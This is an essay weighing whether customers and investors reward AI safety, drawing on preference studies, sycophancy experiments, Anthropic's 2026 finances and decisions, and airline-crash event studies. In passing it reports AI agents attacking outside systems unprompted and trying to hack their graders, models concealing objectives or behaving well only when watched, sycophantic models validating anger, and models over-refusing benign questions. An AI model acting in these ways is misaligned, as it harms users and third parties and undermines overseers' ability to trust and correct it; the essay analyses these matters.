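Customers are more likely to notice a model that refuses reasonable questions. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) covers questions about the cultures of 16 countries. Models given the usual training to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The gap depended on the training and had little to do with a model's size, and in two families of models it widened with each further stage of training. On some questions a model refused even though its internal probabilities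 matched the human data, so the user missed an answer the model could have given.

These costs are side effects, so a developer can probably reduce all of them with better methods. The cost of reducing catastrophic risk may be inherent. A model that knows no advanced virology is safer for the public but worth less to a drug company, and better training will not change that.

### What consumers say they would pay

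Economists often estimate the value of a feature by asking people to choose repeatedly between imaginary products. The value is the discount that would make up for losing the feature. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, used this method with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user made six choices between two subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether people might read the user's conversations, whether the company would train its models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content.

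On average, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the average for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

All three features protect the customer, but the most valuable one may conflict with protecting everyone else, because human review is one way a developer can catch someone using its model to plan an attack.

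Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, used a similar design, called a conjoint experiment, with 1,989 people in the United States. They asked about five uses of AI: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. The AI's purpose affected demand most, and people were least interested in romance. Privacy and personalisation also changed demand. Making the service free raised interest sharply, but less for friendship and romance, where people seemed to worry about what using it would imply about them. A developer that charges for extra privacy therefore has to compete with free products that many people find very attractive.

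Customers may respond more to legal protection than to information about the risks. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, asked 1,734 people in the United States and Europe about an imaginary app that would read their email and help them write. Respondents were 8 to 11 percentage points more willing to use the app if it kept their data in the European Union instead of Hong Kong. More detail about the privacy risks made no significant difference in the main analysis, but it made people less willing to use the app when the researchers applied stricter rules about whom to include. People who can't inspect a company's systems may reasonably take the law it operates under as a sign of how it will behave.

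Another American experiment may show whether consumers care who provides their AI assistant. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) plan to have about 5,000 people choose between assistants that differ in provider, performance, access and price. Half of them will also see a public-sector assistant. Lee and Yang scheduled the experiment for January to April 2026, but their trial registry entry contains no results. The features it lists do not include safety, so the results may reveal more about trust in government than about demand for safer models.

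### Stated prices and real purchases

More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues likewise found a "stark disconnect" between concern and behaviour among 300 American ChatGPT users.

One reason for the gap is that people spend imaginary money more freely than their own. Another is that an experiment tells people about features they would otherwise overlook. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their usual assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, than otherwise similar people who did not. That is twice the difference associated with one extra point of concern on a five-point scale. If knowing leads people to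 protect themselves, clearer labels would bring real purchases closer to what people say they want. But the link may not be causal, because people who already protect themselves are also more likely to read the policy.

The $11.20 figure also looks high next to what people think chatbots are worth altogether. Brynjolfsson's *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports how much American adults would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, but the median was $11.40, because a minority valued them very highly. The two studies sampled different groups, and Zou's prices leave out cases where someone rejected both subscriptions. Still, it is hard to believe that a typical user would pay almost as much to keep reviewers out as the whole product is worth to her. The ranking of the three features in Zou's experiment is probably more reliable than the dollar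 amounts.

The more trusted assistant doesn't necessarily have the larger market share either. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%.

### What businesses buy

Businesses have stronger reasons than individuals to pay for product safety. A bank whose chatbot gives false advice may have to compensate its customers, and the bank's lawyers and security staff can examine a supplier before the bank signs a contract. Corporate software buyers commonly ask for evidence of secure systems, limits on how the supplier uses their data, and promises about who pays if something goes wrong. But large AI contracts are seldom public, so there is little direct evidence of how much more these buyers will pay for a safer model.

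Zou does report who pays for each assistant:

| Assistant | Users who pay for it themselves | Users whose employer or school pays |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25% | 7% |
| Claude | 23% | 11% |
| Gemini | 12% | 6% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 8% | 20% |

Copilot has by far the largest share of users on employer or school plans, yet people who ranked it against ChatGPT or Gemini tended to trust it less. Employers evidently don't choose an assistant only by how much individuals trust it. They may have good reasons to trust Copilot themselves, such as Microsoft's security controls, or they may find it convenient because they already use Microsoft's office software. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

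Fortune credited Anthropic's focus on safety with winning it large corporate clients, which is plausible if those clients took safety to mean reliability and security. A company that lets an AI agent handle its files and payments wants the agent to stay within its instructions and ignore malicious commands hidden in a web page. Developers need to solve similar problems to keep more powerful systems under control and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Demand for dependable agents could therefore fund some research that also protects the public.

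Profit incentives stop favoring safety when the buyer can't see the problem. A company can test whether an agent does its accounts properly, but a model that would help a terrorist, or one that behaves well only while it is being watched, could pass all of those tests. The buyer has little reason to pay for further tests, since the harm would fall on other people.

### When customers prefer the less safe model

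Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted.

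OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, results on its standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

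OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after the release started. User feedback helped prompt this fast correction. The company also promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial users approve. But this fault was visible in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI could restore the previous version within about a day. A dangerous capability might be harder to notice or to undo.

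When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company soon brought the old model back for paying subscribers. The protesters were self-selected, and they weren't necessarily asking for flattery, because OpenAI had corrected GPT-4o to be less flattering months earlier. But the protests showed that a developer can lose goodwill by removing a personality that people are attached to.

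Experiments give better evidence about flattery itself. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, participants rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that reported it, they were also 13% more likely to want to use the source again. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem.

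They compared an AI that endorsed what the user had done with one that disapproved, so some participants may just have disliked being told off. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also tested a neutral version. They had 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the best advice.

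In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues saw no sign that participants tired of flattery from an AI. Those with a flattering AI felt more understood by it as the weeks passed. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than participants with a neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

Flattery is only part of what people like, however. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people in 52 countries compare an ordinary model with versions trained on users' preferences. Participants rated the trained versions 4 to 6 points higher out of 100 and said they would pay an extra $0.33 to $0.43 a week for them. The trained versions were more sycophantic, but they also gave longer and more specific answers. The study estimated that the extra flattery raised ratings by about one point and the extra detail by about two.

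A developer may also gain nothing by flattering people more than its model already does. In Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the researchers gave the same model different instructions. They checked how often it held on to correct answers when a user argued against them, and how often it agreed with opinions that a user had stated:

| Instructions to the model | Correct answers under pressure | Agreement with the user's opinion |
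|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| None | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Put agreement first | 8.7% | 89.5% |

About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss politics or improve an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the emails they finished with it were about as good. They rated the two flattering versions no higher than the model without instructions. Companies may therefore lose customers by making a model more candid, without gaining any by adding more flattery.

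Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than anything else when saying what they want from AI. But customers don't always punish a fault that harms them, because some faults, such as flattery, are pleasant. In the simple model, a developer that loses sales by making its product more candid has a negative r, so each dollar it spends on candour costs it more than a dollar.

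### Buyers and voters

People ask for much stronger protection when they answer as voters. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported a poll of 1,007 likely US voters. They preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The question described standards meant to stop AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, and customers have the least reason to pay for that kind of safety. Poll respondents pay nothing for their answers, just like people making imaginary purchases, and a policy institute chose the wording. But majorities this large are unlikely to come from the wording alone.

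A customer can consistently want a law requiring safer AI and decline to pay more for a safer model. Suppose a model with strong safeguards against catastrophe costs an extra $5 a month. A customer who switches to it pays an extra $60 a year, but the danger to her hardly changes because everyone else can still use the riskier models. If a law makes every developer add the safeguards, she may pay the same $60, but she is protected from the other models too. Hart and Zingales's shareholders are in the same position when they would vote for the clean plan but sell their shares to the bidder who will drop it.

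Weak sales of safer AI would therefore be poor evidence that the public doesn't care about catastrophic risk, but they would still leave a developer without the revenue to pay for reducing it. Customers do pay for models that follow instructions and get things right, and businesses have good reason to pay for security. Some consumers pay for privacy, though far fewer than say they care about it. Candour is harder to sell, because people often like a model less when it disagrees with them. The evidence that people want strangers protected from a catastrophe comes from voters.

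## What has caution cost Anthropic, and what has it earned?

Anthropic comes closer than any other company to testing whether customers and investors will reward caution, because it sells itself as the safety-minded frontier developer. In 2026 it turned down a military customer's terms, held back its strongest model, and monitored business customers who wanted privacy. It also dropped a promise to pause that year, then delayed its next model anyway. Its stock market filing made its finances public, so outsiders can now compare these decisions with its sales.

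*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the quarterly figures from the version of the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 2 November. The first-quarter figures below are calculated from Rijo's by subtraction, and the growth rates come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Decisions |
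|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion | Refusal of the Pentagon's terms; end of the pledge to pause |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion | Mythos Preview restricted; Fable 5 released with safeguards |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion | Looser data rules for Fable; call for a slower industry |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it was a year earlier. The company blamed the quarter's loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, neither of which is a cost of caution. But calculating what caution cost Anthropic would require knowing how much it would have sold if it had decided differently, which the accounts can't show.

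### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). The two sides later disagreed over whether the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow this because it would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Claude.

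The contract itself was a small loss. It equalled about 14% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter the company signed it, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in the contract's value every 26 hours. The designation could cost far more, because it also affects private companies that sell to the military. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. It also warned that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts, and outsiders can't count the deals that never reached negotiation.

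The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The two-to-one majority found ample support for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk.

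On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

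Anthropic's gains are harder to trace. Its refusal may have won some public sympathy, and a refusal that costs money is better evidence of a company's principles than a published policy. Zou's respondents tended to trust Claude more than ChatGPT, but no evidence links that to the dispute. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, so if the designation drove customers away, spending by others more than made up for the loss.

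The dispute also complicates the proposal to make safety profitable through law. The people whom mass surveillance or autonomous weapons might harm are mostly not Anthropic's customers, and markets reward a company least for refusing work on behalf of outsiders. Supporters of the proposal hope that government will make harming outsiders expensive, but in this case the government was also a customer, and its response made protecting them expensive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the court that leaving the ruling in place would expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A smaller developer with more of its revenue in defence might well accept the terms.

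### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

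The direct cost to Anthropic was therefore about two months of sales of its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to most of its customers. Those customers could still buy other Claude models, so Anthropic lost only the extra they would have spent on a better one. It might not have had enough computing power to serve them all anyway, since it soon had to rent much more at short notice. Anthropic's sales rose by 144% that quarter without a general release of Mythos Preview, and nobody knows how much faster they would have grown with one.

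Holding the model back also drew attention to it. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and had proved that AI models were now tools of national strategic consequence. Such a warning also advertises Anthropic's model to buyers who want a capable one, though that doesn't make it false. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

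A company with a seven-month lead can accept a two-month delay much more easily, even if it cares only about winning, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The episode is therefore consistent with Anthropic putting caution first or simply having time to spare. Distinguishing the two would require a case in which Anthropic held back a model that a rival had already matched.

### Fable's safeguards and the customers who objected

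With Fable, Anthropic's caution conflicted with what customers wanted. Anthropic stored prompts to its most capable models, along with the responses, to look for misuse. Many businesses prefer "zero data retention," which means the supplier stores neither. Hospitals and law firms, for example, have confidential information to protect.

Anthropic had its own reasons for keeping the records. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), it described attempted misuse ranging from fraud to cyberattacks in which AI agents acted destructively on their own. Some attackers had used credentials stolen from Anthropic's business customers, and such use is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. The monitoring therefore protected some of the customers who disliked it, as well as third parties.

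On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers in fields including finance, healthcare and law. The records would still be kept, but in cloud storage that the customer controls. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

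Between those dates, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until the new system was ready. It therefore went weeks or months without records from those customers that it had considered important for catching dangerous misuse. This is a fairly clear example of commercial pressure loosening a safeguard. But the same pressure led Anthropic to design a system that might satisfy both sides, and a company that could ignore its customers would have had less reason to try. It is not yet clear how well monitoring works if the customer misusing the model also controls the records.

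The objections seem to have reduced sales. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter and notes that the S-1 discusses the problem. His other reasons are unrelated to safety: users disliked several versions of the cheaper Claude Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may dip over the summer. No public figures show how much each reason contributed. Still, of Anthropic's decisions in 2026, the one on data retention provides the strongest evidence that a safeguard lost the company business, and it is also the one Anthropic partly reversed.

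### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when investors valued the company at around $4 billion. The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says only one of the policy's commitments really bound the company, a promise to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, a new version replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps," goals that Anthropic publishes and then grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company no longer thought it made sense to make commitments on its own. *Longitudinal review*, published on an anonymous website critical of Anthropic, reports that the company also said it had been partly wrong about how the policy would work.

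A promise to pause costs a company nothing until it has to pause. By 2026, keeping the promise could have been ruinous for Anthropic because of how much computing it was committing to buy. Dropping the promise removed that danger. The time to pause may also have been getting closer. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

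The change looks like amoral drift, though it happened without a takeover bid. Kaplan said the pressure came from competitors who had made no similar promise. The company's defence has some merit, because if one developer stops and the others carry on, the world still faces most of the danger and loses the influence of the developer that stopped. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the main change since then was how much the company stood to lose.

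Anthropic paid for the decision in trust among people who follow AI safety closely. There is no sign that it paid among customers.

### What the company told investors

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as a selling point on the first page of the prospectus. It states that the company's form as a public benefit corporation is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, and that the company's trust helps it balance its goals.

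About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic discusses its dispute with the Pentagon and warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline." The models also do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Investors would lose money if any of these risks led to a serious failure, so the company's interest overlaps with the public's, at least for failures that the company would survive and have to pay for.

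Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing, because it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. This matters for the proposal because if Anthropic believed that investors would pay extra for costly caution, it would have good reason to emphasise that caution. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the brand, but told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models.

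Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly. Two days before the listing, the company was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $74 billion, including the extra shares offered to the banks handling the sale. It instead priced the shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported.

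Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its duty to weigh the public interest, a fight with the US government and a warning about human extinction. That doesn't mean they value its caution, because an identical company without the public benefit duty might have sold for more, and no such company exists for comparison. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth less than the $2 trillion that reports before the sale had suggested it was aiming for, but the gap could have had many causes, including general nerves about AI shares.

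### The delay of 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, with no effect on the models already on sale. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

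This is the closest Anthropic has come to paying for caution with speed, and it qualifies the view that it will slow down only if everyone does. A rough ceiling on the cost comes from supposing that all of the company's growth depends on new models, so that six lost weeks push its whole sales curve back by six weeks. If revenue grows by 47% every 13 weeks, then at any later date it would be lower than otherwise by

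1 − 1/1.47^(6/13) ≈ 16%

until Anthropic caught up. On a quarter as large as the last one, that is about $2.8 billion. The real figure is probably smaller, because customers will keep buying the current models and Anthropic can use the idle computers to serve them. It could be larger if a rival releases a better model first and keeps the customers it wins. The transfer of staff may turn out to cost more than the six weeks, since people who used to make models more capable will be doing something else well after January.

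Anthropic gets some of the benefit of its caution. Its model weights are among the most valuable things it owns, and someone who stole them could offer much the same product. Even a company with no concern for the public would spend heavily on guarding its weights. Alignment work is more of a mix of public benefit and self-interest, because customers also want agents that follow instructions.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For a company of this size, that is a gain of at least tens of billions of dollars, many times the rough upper limit on one quarter's loss. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but the rise alone doesn't show that.

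The usual way to test such a conclusion is an event study, a method that estimates the effect of news on a company's value from the abnormal movement of its share price. "Abnormal" means the part that the rest of the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it tends to move with the market. Researchers often estimate both from several months of earlier trading. Anthropic had traded for only six days, so nobody could estimate either with any confidence, or say how unusual a 7% move was. The price fell 13% between the opening and the close on the first day. If the shares typically moved by 5% a day, chance alone would produce a rise or fall of 7% or more on about one day in six.

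Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the company published four papers on the day of the announcement about lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Some investors may have bought the shares despite the delay because they thought this showed how strong Anthropic's unreleased models were.

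Even a change in share price caused only by the delay would have several possible explanations. Shareholders might expect customers to value the caution, or they might expect Amodei's essay to lead to rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals. They might also have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks. The opening price reflects what the first few traders that morning thought the news was worth to them, not whether the delay made anyone safer. Researchers have only one such announcement so far, and they will need many more, from several companies, to learn how markets treat caution.

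### Trust or better code?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon, restricted a model and still multiplied its revenue by twelve in a year. Supporters of the race to the top can cite this as evidence, but Anthropic also had some of the best models for writing software. Much of its growth has come from businesses and developers who use its programming tools, and they might have bought those tools even from a company with no reputation for safety.

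In February Anthropic both defied the Pentagon and dropped its promise to pause, and in the next full quarter its revenue grew by 144%. Because both decisions came in the same month, the growth is no better evidence that the defiance raised revenue than that breaking the promise did. The simplest explanation is that most customers weren't following either decision.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's S-1 put its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. If that ratio held for the whole business, customers whom Anthropic already had a year ago would account for roughly three quarters of its third-quarter revenue. Customers mostly increase their spending this much because they have found more uses for a tool, but how much they trust it may affect how many uses they allow. For example, a bank that lets an agent draft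 emails in January and handle payments in September has presumably become more confident that the agent will behave. Product safety and usefulness are hardest to tell apart in cases like this. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the preceding twelve months, and companies that spend so much can afford to examine a supplier carefully.

The third-quarter slowdown is the closest thing to a test of whether trust drives Anthropic's growth. The quality of its models relative to its rivals' changed over the summer, but its reputation for caution did not obviously change. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and contractual discounts alone reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, which suggests that customers were comparing prices. This points to quality and cost as the main drivers of growth. Someone who believes in the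 value of trust could reply that 47% in three months is extraordinary for a company in a difficult period, and that Anthropic's reputation may have kept customers from leaving. The published figures don't rule that out.

OpenAI's experience that summer supports the same conclusion as the slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei considered the incident one of two reasons to slow the whole industry down. Yet according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when it should have gained ground if customers punished developers for signs of catastrophic risk. Customers may have noticed that Anthropic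 had had similar, less severe incidents, which Amodei acknowledges, or they may have seen no reason to change suppliers over something that had not harmed them.

Better evidence would come from purchases where the rival models were about equal in quality and price, so that buyers had to choose by reputation. Large buyers presumably make such choices fairly often, but they rarely publish their reasons.

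### Who should pay for slowing down?

Amodei believes the record vindicates his strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The events of 2026 support a more modest claim, that a developer with a leading product can turn down some money, hold back one model for a couple of months and postpone another without driving away its customers or investors. They don't show that caution produced Anthropic's growth, or that a developer in third place could do the same.

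Amodei's explanation of how a race to the top works relies more on recruiting than on customers. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He mentions customers only afterwards, saying that something similar "sometimes" happens with them. On this account, Anthropic mostly gains talent from its caution, but several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Jacob Coxon, an employee who resigned over safety concerns, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

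The day before, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) says the coalition accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Such a mixed group is unlikely to have signed for the same reason, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how many people accept the argument.

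Supporters see Anthropic's revenue as evidence that a careful company can survive at the frontier, while the coalition sees it as money for the race. Showing that caution is profitable wouldn't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about whether a careful developer at the frontier does more to make the industry safer than to speed it up. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field.

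He argues that others must share the burden. The September essay groups the steps by who must take them. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a developer keeps its safety promises. Limiting the rate of progress would require agreement from other companies in democratic countries, and some forms of agreement are legally difficult enough to need government support. A third step would also require authoritarian governments to take part. He argues that slowing down together would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

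Amodei had already called for laws that would keep models off the market if they failed outside tests. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that in November he also wanted the law to block the training of models whose capabilities had advanced faster than their safety. He rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

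The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but objects to letting the apparent winner of the race design the remedy. A common speed limit would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing, and that embedded supervisors are effective in banking because the government can impose serious penalties. The laws Amodei wants would partly address the point about penalties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic complaint that Amodei asserts, but never really argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly.

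In one of the November proposals, Amodei calls for a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The wait would directly slow recursive self-improvement, but a company that waited alone would give its rivals a two- or three-month advantage with each generation of models. For now, Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed period.

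## Has safety paid in other industries?

Airlines, car makers and drug companies, unlike AI developers, have had hundreds of accidents and recalls. Economists have spent decades using event studies to estimate how much these cost shareholders.

### How an event study works

Suppose an airline's shares usually move by 1.2% for each 1% move in the market. On the first trading day after one of its planes crashes, the market falls by 0.5%, so the shares would be expected to fall by about 0.6%. If they fall by 4%, the abnormal return, the part not due to the market's movement, is −3.4%. The next day the market rises by 1% and the shares rise by 0.5% instead of the expected 1.2%, an abnormal return of −0.7%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −4.1%, a loss of $82 million for an airline worth $2 billion.

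That fall could still be due to chance. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, their standard deviation over two days is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. A move of 4.1% or more in either direction would then happen about one time in seven without any crash. Researchers therefore average over many crashes. With 50 crashes, the standard error shrinks to 2.8/√50, or about 0.4 points, and an average fall of 4.1% would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

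The result is investors' estimate of the profit the company will lose, whether through fines, higher insurance premiums or departing customers. It leaves out harm to anyone else. The estimate is reliable only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened to the company on those days.

### Air crashes

Air crashes are highly visible safety failures, but airlines' shareholders lose little from them. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of this research, puts the average loss at $12 million in 1990 dollars. If a crash killed 100 people and each life were valued at $3 million, the deaths alone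 would cost society 25 times as much. Insurers compensate the victims' families but spread much of the cost across other airlines, including careful ones.

Borenstein and Zimmerman also found that crashes had almost no effect on ticket sales before the US government deregulated fares in 1978. In 13 later accidents, the airline lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though this estimate was barely statistically significant. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a larger effect in Taiwan, where airlines lost about 22% of monthly demand for two and a half months after a crash. Demand for their rivals fell too, by 5%, so some passengers must have stopped flying for a while.

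Insurers seem to have responded more reliably than passengers. Rose describes research by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney in which airlines lost 2.3% of their value over two days when their pilots were at fault for a crash. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of that loss. When the airline was not to blame, the fall was about half as large, but the samples were too small to show that investors distinguished between the two kinds of crash.

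Reputation may still matter even if the reaction to an accident is weak. Rose points out that passengers know even a careful airline will occasionally crash, so they may learn little from one accident. Airlines might still be careful because they expect passengers to desert any company that becomes plainly reckless. But the same data would also fit a market in which passengers ignore safety. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in share prices after accidents but concluded that these gave airlines no direct motive to improve.

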